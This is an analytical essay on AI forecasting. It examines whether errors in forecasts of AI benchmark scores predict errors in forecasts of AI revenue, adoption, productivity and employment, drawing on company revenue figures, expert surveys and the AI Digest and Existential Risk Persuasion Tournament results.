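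Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment differs from diffusion because people with access to a model may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. They cite a different survey of doctors, by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures come from about the same time, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Neither survey measured how much treatment improved.

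The newsletter accepts that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The speedup may be larger than that, since much of the delay in adopting electricity came from buying equipment and building power stations. But giving a doctor a chatbot is more like connecting an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft than rebuilding the factory. The doctor may work a little better, but the hospital's appointments, staffing and billing stay the same.

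The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help with its own adoption. Because language models resemble people in some ways, an office can use one much as a lawyer uses a paralegal, without redesigning everything first. More advanced AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and eventually help persuade officials to cut red tape. An electric motor could do none of this, which is the main reason to doubt that historical adoption lags apply to AI.

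How much this would help depends on how much of the lag is work rather than waiting. Suppose that, of the 15 years in the example, nine are spent on work that AI can do, such as writing software and training staff, and six on waiting for contracts to expire, trials to finish and legislatures to act. If AI does the work four and a half times as fast, the nine years become two and the lag falls to eight. Even if AI does the work instantly, the lag is still six years and transformation comes in 2041. Better AI can then shorten the lag only by shortening the waiting, for example by persuading officials.

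The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, because a country or firm that moves first gains an advantage and others must follow or fall behind. This is a good reply to the claim that a law could block deployment permanently, since every country would have to keep the same ban forever. It is a weaker reply when the obstacle is a shortage of power or equipment, which affects bold adopters too. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms must build robots or refit factories, but does not think they are insurmountable.

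*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will progress.

### Telling the models apart

To tell the models apart, researchers would need to know, for kinds of work such as translation, customer service and programming, when AI could first do the work to an employer's standard and when half of employers were using AI for it. If the lag is fixed, the gap between those dates would be about the same for work that AI mastered early and work that it mastered late, whereas if AI speeds up its own adoption, the gap would shrink as AI improves.

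Early data will exaggerate how much lags are shrinking. Any lag that began in 2024 and ended by the end of 2026 lasted at most three years, and longer lags that began in 2024 won't have an end date yet. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which they give a random half of a group of firms AI agents to help install new systems, then check whether those firms finish sooner than the rest.

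If AI can already do the work but deployment is waiting on some other requirement, deployment should jump once that requirement is met. If the obstacle is a law, several kinds of work that AI learned to do in different years would all change soon after the law does, and AI use would diverge between countries that have the same models but different laws. If the obstacle is electricity, customers would want more AI than suppliers can run, so they would face waits and rising prices. Falling prices and idle computers would suggest some other cause.

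A permanent obstacle is the hardest to detect early. The usual S-shaped curve for the spread of a technology is

share using it = *M* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)),

where *M* is the ceiling that use eventually approaches, *t* is time, *b* sets the speed and *a* the starting point. While use is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost purely exponential, and a high ceiling reached late looks much like a low ceiling reached soon. Take two kinds of work in which 1% of firms use AI, with use at first doubling about once a year. In one the ceiling is 100%, and in the other an obstacle keeps it at 20%. After three years, the shares are 7.5% and 5.9%, a difference that an ordinary survey could easily miss. After six years, they are 39% and 15%.

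## How forecasts of AI revenue, adoption and productivity fared

Some forecasts of AI revenue can already be checked, and AI companies have mostly brought in more revenue than they expected. Forecasts of adoption are harder to grade because different measures give different results. Nearly all forecasts about productivity and jobs are for future dates, and it will take years to learn how long capable AI needs to change an economy.

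### Revenue

Shortly after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022). By August 2023, its revenue was about $80 million a month, Fortune (2023) reported. At that rate, three months' revenue would exceed the forecast for all of 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

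That $3.7 billion consisted of $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from everything else. Without ChatGPT, revenue would have roughly matched the original forecast for 2024. OpenAI did not yet charge for ChatGPT in December 2022, and Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher, told Dastin and colleagues that he didn't think the company had meant to make a business of it. OpenAI knew what its model could do but underestimated how many people would pay to use it.

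Anthropic also underestimated its revenue. *Anthropic Projects At Least $850 Million in Annualized Revenue Rate Next Year* (Heeter and Palazzolo) reported that the company had raised its forecast for the end of 2024 by 70% in three months. The result beat even the higher figure, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering ‘Manus’ Sensation* (Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo). *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that revenue for 2025 exceeded both Anthropic's base case, given in Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), and its best case, given by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic surpassed its later plan for 2026, given in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*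 (Nolan, 2026).

In the table, annualised revenue means the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year.

| Made in | Company | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | OpenAI | $200 million in 2023 | About $80 million a month by August |
| Dec 2022 | OpenAI | $1 billion in 2024 | About $3.7 billion |
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | $500 million annualised at the end of 2024 | $1 billion |
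| Dec 2023 | Anthropic | Over $850 million annualised at the end of 2024 | $1 billion |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI | $11.6 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | $2.2 billion in 2025, or $3.7 billion at best | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | $12 billion in 2027, or $34.5 billion at best | Unresolved |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | $15.2 billion in 2026 | $33.3 billion by the end of September |
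| Dec 2025 | Anthropic | $28–32 billion annualised at the end of 2026 | Unresolved, but over $30 billion by about April |
| 2026 | OpenAI | About $62 billion annualised at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI | About $105 billion in 2027 | Unresolved |

Every forecast here for a completed calendar year was too low, but by varying amounts. OpenAI beat its 2025 forecast by only about 12%, while Anthropic earned double its base case. Anthropic then earned more than twice its 2026 forecast with three months of the year left. It reached its more cautious goal for the end of 2026, $28 billion in annualised revenue, in about four months instead of twelve, as The Information reported. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that is an error of about −1.1, close to the −1.5 for Hypermind's forecast of MATH.

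The companies showed these forecasts to investors, so they had the same reason to exaggerate as the carmakers that promised robotaxis, but their sales exceeded the forecasts. A company also gains by beating its own targets, which may have kept the base cases low, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic beat its *best* case for 2025 by about 25%.

A better reason for caution is that these two companies did best. In 2022, some large venture-capital firms declined to invest in OpenAI, and Dastin and colleagues named Cohere, Adept and Stability AI as other newcomers to the market. A table of every AI startup's forecasts would probably contain many that were too high. Selection can't fully explain the low forecasts, though, because the forecasters in the 2025 survey also greatly underestimated the combined revenue of three leading companies.

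OpenAI most recently overpredicted its revenue. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* had reported growth of nearly 50% in the previous quarter. Insiders told The Wall Street Journal that customers had not increased their spending, and blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Google's new model was winning customers at the same time. One company's revenue depends partly on its rivals, so a forecast of it can be wrong even if the forecaster judged demand for AI correctly.

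Growth at Anthropic has slowed as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company had earned $11.6 billion in the previous three months, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and the dollar increase fell from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. One slower quarter doesn't establish a new trend, but extending the second quarter's growth rate would have produced a third-quarter forecast of about $28 billion.

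Anthropic's forecasts for 2027 are still unresolved, even though its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 almost equalled the best case. Revenue, unlike a record benchmark score, can fall, and many of the company's largest customers have no long-term contract.

OpenAI underestimated its costs more than its sales. According to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the company now expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than it had forecast. It also expects to use up $45 billion in cash, 80% more than it forecast in February, because supplying AI and developing its next models are costing more than it planned.

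### Why revenue is not the same as value

Some of these comparisons depend on whether the forecaster meant annualised revenue at the end of the year or revenue earned during it. Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little under $10 billion at the end of 2025, but the company earned less than half of that during the year because most of the growth came late. A forecast of "$7 billion for 2025" would have been too low by the first measure and too high by the second.

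Companies also calculate annualised revenue in different ways. The usual method multiplies a month's revenue by 12. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

Revenue figures also depend on how companies count sales made through partners. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for access to Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic could record either $100 or $80. AI stocks fell in October 2026 on an Axios report that OpenAI's widely quoted annualized revenue of $70 billion counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that the usual figure was about $20 billion lower (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Nearly half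 of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its lead over OpenAI is partly due to how it counts those sales.

Even perfectly accurate revenue figures measure what customers pay, not what they gain. If a $20 monthly subscription saves an accountant ten hours a month worth $50 each, AI revenue rises by $20 while the accountant gains time worth $500. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to revenue. When prices fall, revenue can shrink while customers get more from AI. For example, if a company halves its price and customers use 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

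Revenue can also exaggerate value. A firm that spends $1 million on AI agents and then abandons them adds as much to revenue as a firm that spends the same amount on agents that work. Some revenue can come from an AI company's own investors. The Information reported that SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, promised to pay OpenAI $3 billion a year for its products. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules. If those customers used AI for fraud, their gains did not benefit the economy.

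Customers may also be paying less than the service costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Some of its spending went on research for future models rather than on serving present customers, but if OpenAI had to cover all its costs from sales, it would have to raise prices and customers would buy less.

Anthropic's revenue figures are fragile because a few customers account for a large share of them. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. By the first nine months of 2026, the top five provided about a quarter, so the company had become less dependent on any single customer. If a large customer resells Claude inside its own product, the value depends on whether that product's users find it useful, which Anthropic's sales figures don't measure.

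OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That is about a tenth of 1% of the world's output. Revenue can therefore be three times the forecast and still have almost no visible effect on economic growth. The misses are good evidence that people will pay for AI sooner than its makers expected, the reverse of what happened with robotaxis. But they concern a very early part of the path to transformation.

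### Adoption

AI revenue can rise because more people use AI or because the same people use it more. Surveys can separate the two, but different surveys count different things. A hypothetical town has ten firms of four people and one firm of 60, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it for four hours a week. AI adoption in the town is 9% if a survey counts firms, 30% if it counts workers and 3% if it counts hours worked.

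Published figures differ in much the same way. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and found that 5.4% did in February 2024. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed workers in late 2024 and found that roughly a quarter had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. They estimated that it assisted with about 4% of work hours. Most of the difference comes from what the surveys count, though they were also some months apart. Staff may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing, and a manager may not think of drafting emails as producing goods or services.

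One of the clearest adoption forecasts comes from Murphy and colleagues, who asked the Expert AI Panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. These forecasts are unresolved.

The panel saw a starting share of 2%, which came from an early version of the work by Bick and his colleagues and later turned out to be too low. Their revised range for November 2024 was 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert's 18% was a ninefold increase on the figure the panel saw, but it is little more than a fourfold increase on 4.1%.

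The correction is large compared with the growth the experts expected. For the share to rise from 2% at the end of 2024 to 18% at the end of 2030, it must grow about 43% a year, and at that rate it would take two years to reach 4.1%. Adoption may therefore have already been two years ahead of the forecast when the experts made it. If the share passes 18% before 2030, part of the miss will be due to the old estimate rather than to a misjudgement about AI. People who expected a ninefold increase should have forecast 37% from the corrected figure, so 18% would fall short of the growth they expected.

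If the true share in 2024 was 6.6%, it needs to grow by only 18% a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030, but if it was 1.6%, it needs to grow by about 49% a year. Researchers will have to measure the 2030 share in the same way as the 2024 share, or the result will depend on the survey as much as on adoption.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. If AI assists with 18% of hours and saves a quarter of the time in each, it saves 4.5% of all working time. That would be valuable, but workers who ask a chatbot for help are still doing the job themselves.

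The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey also expected that by 2030 autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips and 15% of adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day, up from 6% at the time of the survey. These forecasts are unresolved too.

ChatGPT is a less precise example of underpredicted adoption. In December 2022, when ChatGPT had just over a million users, Cowen said its use had grown much faster than OpenAI expected. But OpenAI had not published a numerical forecast, so there is no way to calculate the error.

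### Productivity

Economists have given very different estimates of how AI will affect productivity. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity. Karger and colleagues collect several estimates in between, from Aghion and Bunel, two OECD teams led by Filippucci, and Arnon, who used a Wharton School budget model.

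Much of the disagreement comes down to a short calculation. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is roughly

gain = share of the economy's costs in tasks AI improves × average saving on those tasks.

If AI lowers costs by 15% in tasks that account for 5% of all costs, productivity rises by 0.75%, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate for a ten-year period. If AI lowers costs by 30% in tasks that account for 40% of all costs, the gain is 12%, or a little over 1% a year over the same period. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he judged that most tasks exposed to AI either had little value or were tasks AI could not yet do reliably.

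Benchmark misses are therefore directly relevant to these estimates. Aghion and Bunel based theirs on a study of the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with suitable software around it. Models can now do much more, so the share of tasks that AI can do should be higher than the one they used. Their final figure may not have been too low, though, because it also depends on how many firms adopt AI and how often adoption pays.

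The table converts each annual figure into the total gain after ten years. The last column roughly estimates how many years of data would be needed to detect the effect, assuming that productivity growth without AI has a known average and a standard deviation of one percentage point a year. Under that assumption, an effect of *g* percentage points a year reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors after about (2/*g*)² years.

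| Estimate | Added growth a year | Gain after ten years | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | 0.7% | About 800 |
| Arnon (2025) | About 0.15 points | 1.5% | About 180 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points | 3–6% | 11–64 |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14% | 2–25 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5–1.3 points | 5–14% | 2–16 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | About 1.5 points | 16% | About 2 |

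The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Goldman Sachs and OECD figures are for output per worker or per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Still, the last column shows why nobody can check most of these forecasts against national statistics. The effect Acemoglu forecasts would take centuries to detect, though the largest forecast effects should be detectable within a few years of starting.

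In March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Karger and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the whole economy was still difficult to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. This is some evidence against a large, immediate effect. It doesn't refute Goldman Sachs's forecast, because the ten years of faster growth it predicts depend on widespread adoption, which hasn't happened yet. All six estimates in the table remain unresolved.

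Faster growth would not show that AI had raised productivity either, because building AI adds to output before anyone becomes more productive by using it. The economist Jason Furman, whom Murphy and colleagues cite, estimated that spending on computers and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Allowing for what people would otherwise have bought and built, he attributed roughly half of economic growth to the AI boom. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the United States, the construction counts towards output even if nobody ever uses the building. A forecaster who expected AI to raise growth in 2025 by making workers more productive could therefore have predicted the growth rate correctly even if AI's contribution came from investment.

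Most forecasters expect AI to have a modest effect on economic growth over the next few years. The median respondent in each of the five groups Karger and colleagues surveyed expected annual US economic growth of 2.5% in 2030, compared with a typical medium-term forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. The extra half a percentage point may not be entirely due to AI, and it is small enough that one ordinary good or bad year could make the forecast look much better or worse than it was.

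### Jobs

Predictions of rapid job losses are mostly too vague to grade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI will eliminate jobs. Neither gave a number or a date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave both in 2025, when he suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. That prediction is unresolved until 2030. Even then, unemployment of 5% would not prove it wrong, because Amodei said only that the rise could happen and did not say how likely it was.

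The general labour market had not changed much by early 2026. Gimbel and colleagues, whom Karger and colleagues cite, found that the share of US workers in occupations at each level of exposure to AI was broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. The panels surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only slightly by 2030, in line with an ageing population.

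The strongest evidence of an effect on employment concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that, after generative AI came into wide use, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. The 13% fall is relative, so it could mean, for example, that employment fell by 6% in this group and rose by 8% among other workers.

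Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found the same pattern in Denmark. But they also had data on which employers had adopted generative AI, and the decline was not linked to adoption. If AI were replacing young workers, one would expect the firms that used it to have cut back most. Both studies could therefore be right about the decline even if AI did not cause it. Exposed occupations may have lost entry-level jobs because demand for their services fell, or because firms reorganised for other reasons.

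The Danish result is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and stop hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against less direct ones. Firms that adopt AI might take customers from firms that don't, which then cut jobs. Managers might also put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. In both cases, AI would reduce employment at firms that had not adopted it. Denmark may also differ from the United States, so the result can't rule out an effect on American employers.

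The wage evidence is inconclusive. Wages rose in the exposed American jobs as employment fell, whereas a fall in demand for workers alone should push wages down. Karger and colleagues think firms may be relying on fewer, more experienced people. Murphy and colleagues, discussing the same study, suggest that the supply of workers may have fallen instead. Average pay could also have risen without anyone getting a raise. If an office has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, and two juniors leave without being replaced, its average pay rises from $75,000 to about $81,000.

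Even if AI caused the entire decline, the effect is far smaller than the one Amodei described. Suppose young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. If 13% of them lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. Raising unemployment from about 4% in 2025 to 10% would take an effect more than 20 times as large, and it would have to reach the older workers whose jobs have so far changed little.

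## Whether the same forecasters err the same way on economic questions

Most of the forecasting records compared so far come from different groups. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, AI companies underestimated their own revenue, and carmakers expected to deploy robotaxis sooner than they could. But the argument from benchmark misses depends on the same group erring in the same direction on both benchmarks and economic change. Few projects have asked the same people both kinds of question, and most of their economic questions have not resolved yet.

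### The AI Digest survey

The 2025 survey mentioned earlier comes closest to a direct test. AI Digest opened it in December 2024 and asked people to forecast the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came from AI Digest's monthly AI newsletter and from posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. These forecasters were among the most bullish, so their errors are a poor guide to those of superforecasters or economists.

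The last column of the table shows the actual rise divided by the rise the median respondent expected. A figure above 1 means the median respondent underestimated the rise.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
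| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.1 |

The respondents were roughly right about most of the benchmarks, but in forecasting the same year, they made large errors in opposite directions on two real-world outcomes. Revenue rose more than twice as much as they expected, and public concern rose only about a seventh as much as they expected.

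They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks many respondents were right that models would struggle to invent a new weapon, but underestimated how much models could help a novice.

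Some of the accuracy on benchmarks was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The nearly perfect overall forecast of 40% combines forecasts from both periods. OSWorld is also hard to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

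We can't tell from this survey whether β, the transfer coefficient, is low or high, because the benchmark error was close to zero. β multiplies that error, so a β of 0.1 and a β of 1 both predict almost no error on revenue. Revenue was still a big surprise, which shows that forecasters can get an economic question badly wrong for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores.

### How much of the revenue miss was a stale number

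The survey itself may have been one of those reasons, because it gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated revenue figure respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to the newer figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's corrected forecast is lower, at $19.2 billion, because it assumes that revenue would triple, the top of the range many respondents mentioned. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so respondents underestimated growth on either calculation.

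Respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the total and 22 were vague. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did misread the question. Her forecast of $17 billion was close to what the three companies earned over the year. But she writes in Planned Obsolescence that she calculated it by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so she would have given the same answer if she had read the question correctly.

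Respondents were also more overconfident about revenue than about benchmarks. Just over a third gave usable 80% ranges. Those ranges contained the true value 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% on revenue.

### Whether accuracy favoured short timelines

The timelines of the most accurate benchmark forecasters would be informative if their accuracy carried over to forecasts of transformative AI. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.39).

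AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machines was 2030. It says this would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But people who gave later dates forecast the benchmark scores at least as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The project's own staff did well. Of 413 ranked respondents, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Relative to other respondents, Vollmer's weakest forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress than occurred.

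Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3, but she underestimated revenue by almost half. Lowering her revenue forecast to correct for her optimism about benchmarks would have made it less accurate.

Her 2026 forecasts of the time horizon and revenue may both prove too low, whereas her 2025 errors were in opposite directions. Her January forecast of the time horizon now looks too low. Her median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December was $110 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at nearly that rate in the third quarter, so the December figure will probably be somewhat above her median.

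### Short-run accuracy and long-run views in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared it with their estimates of long-run risks, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about the next 75 years than the others.

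A correlation with *views* can't measure whether forecasters' errors carry over from one subject to another, because nobody yet knows which of those views are right. The views were also about catastrophes rather than growth, and a forecaster could expect AI to transform the economy without expecting it to cause a catastrophe. The accuracy scores combine all the subjects, so most of the resolved questions behind them have nothing to do with AI benchmarks. The scores also don't show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little from AI.

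The result also leaves room for a modest link between accuracy and long-run views, though it rules out a strong one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck accounts for two-thirds of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.14, and the institute would probably have reported no significant relationship.

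The tournament's climate questions are better evidence about the direction of error, because they have resolved. The superforecasters who were far too pessimistic about the four AI benchmarks were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Adjusting their hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts to correct for the pessimism they showed on AI would have made both less accurate.

The experts were even more optimistic about green technology, and less pessimistic about AI. This comparison is less useful because the climate and AI experts were presumably mostly different people.

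None of this tests whether AI benchmark errors carry over to *AI's* economic effects. Cheaper computing makes models both better and cheaper to use, but it has little effect on the price of hydrogen. The climate results are evidence against a general bias about technology, but forecasters could still have a bias specific to AI.

### How forecasters revised their own views

Some forecasters evidently think recent progress is relevant to AI's wider impact. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

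Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecasts hardly changed. The superforecasters, whose forecasts had been furthest below the results in the 2022 tournament, raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which brought them close to the experts' average.

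In the nine months between the surveys, AI greatly exceeded the panel's expectations on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. But revenue also grew quickly, and panellists used newer models themselves, so the benchmark results may have had little to do with the change in their answers. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. In any case, the revisions show only how much forecasters believe benchmark results carry over to economic questions, and they could be wrong about that.

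### Dates from benchmarks and dates from revenue

Another approach is to extrapolate a benchmark and an economic measure separately and see whether they lead to the same date. The AI Futures Project did this in its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. It estimated when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It extrapolated separately from METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters.

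The programming method starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. In this method, the gain doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival in May 2028.

That date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up developers at the start, which nobody has measured well. METR's second trial with developers measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low. Anthropic's employees estimate theirs at about 4 times, which is probably biased upwards. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, raising the starting speed-up from 1.2 to 4 moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027.

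For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on this index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects growth to slow, so it assumes that revenue is currently growing fivefold to sevenfold a year. It then has to guess how much the company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, because there is no record of what revenue goes with such a system. If revenue must grow 30-fold, that takes 21 months at sevenfold annual growth and 25 months at fivefold. If it must grow 100-fold, that takes 34 months at fivefold annual growth.

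Kokotajlo saw the agreement between the three methods as some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the dates. But the methods are not fully independent, because one person's guesses went into all of them and they all rely on the same model of how fast AI capability grows. A mistake in that model would move every date together. The project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple programming model before choosing his inputs for it.

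Who makes the forecast seems to matter more than which method they use. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo is the most bullish of them, and even his earlier median was around the end of 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much faster AI was progressing. But Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter to about 4.7-fold a year, just below the range the project had assumed in August. On its own, that slowdown would move the revenue-based date slightly later.

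Even perfect agreement would provide little evidence about economic transformation. The Automated Coder is a capability inside an AI company, and the revenue method uses sales to estimate when that capability will arrive, not how the rest of the economy will respond.

### Why 421 forecasters can amount to one observation

Having hundreds of respondents in a survey hardly helps to estimate β, because they all forecast the same Cybench score and the same revenue figure. Suppose respondents who gave low forecasts for Cybench also gave low forecasts for revenue. Their errors on the two questions would be correlated, but only because their forecasts were. The correlation would be exactly the same if revenue had come in at $5 billion. It would show that some people are generally more bullish than others, but not that surprising scores tend to come with surprising revenue.

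Researchers need many pairs of benchmark and economic outcomes to learn whether surprises in one tend to accompany surprises in the other. The AI Digest survey has five benchmark results but only one revenue result, and all six depended on the same year of AI progress. Reasoning models such as o3 improved scores on several tests and probably increased sales too. The survey's other non-benchmark result, public concern, doesn't measure economic change.

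The survey's forecasts also covered only about a year, whereas forecasts of transformative AI often look decades ahead. Over one year, companies can sell more of an existing product, but few can reorganise around it. A β estimated from one-year revenue forecasts could therefore differ greatly from the β for a 20-year forecast of economic growth.

### A study that could estimate the transfer coefficient

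In a better study, the same people would forecast a benchmark result and an economic outcome for each of many kinds of work, both for the same date. For bookkeeping, they might forecast the best AI score on a test of real accounts at the end of 2028 and the share of bookkeeping hours that firms will have handed over to AI by then. Other pairs could cover translation, customer service and programming. Researchers would convert each error into a proportional error in waiting time and estimate β as the slope of the economic errors on the benchmark errors. Repeating the study with horizons of one, three and five years would show whether β changes with the forecast horizon.

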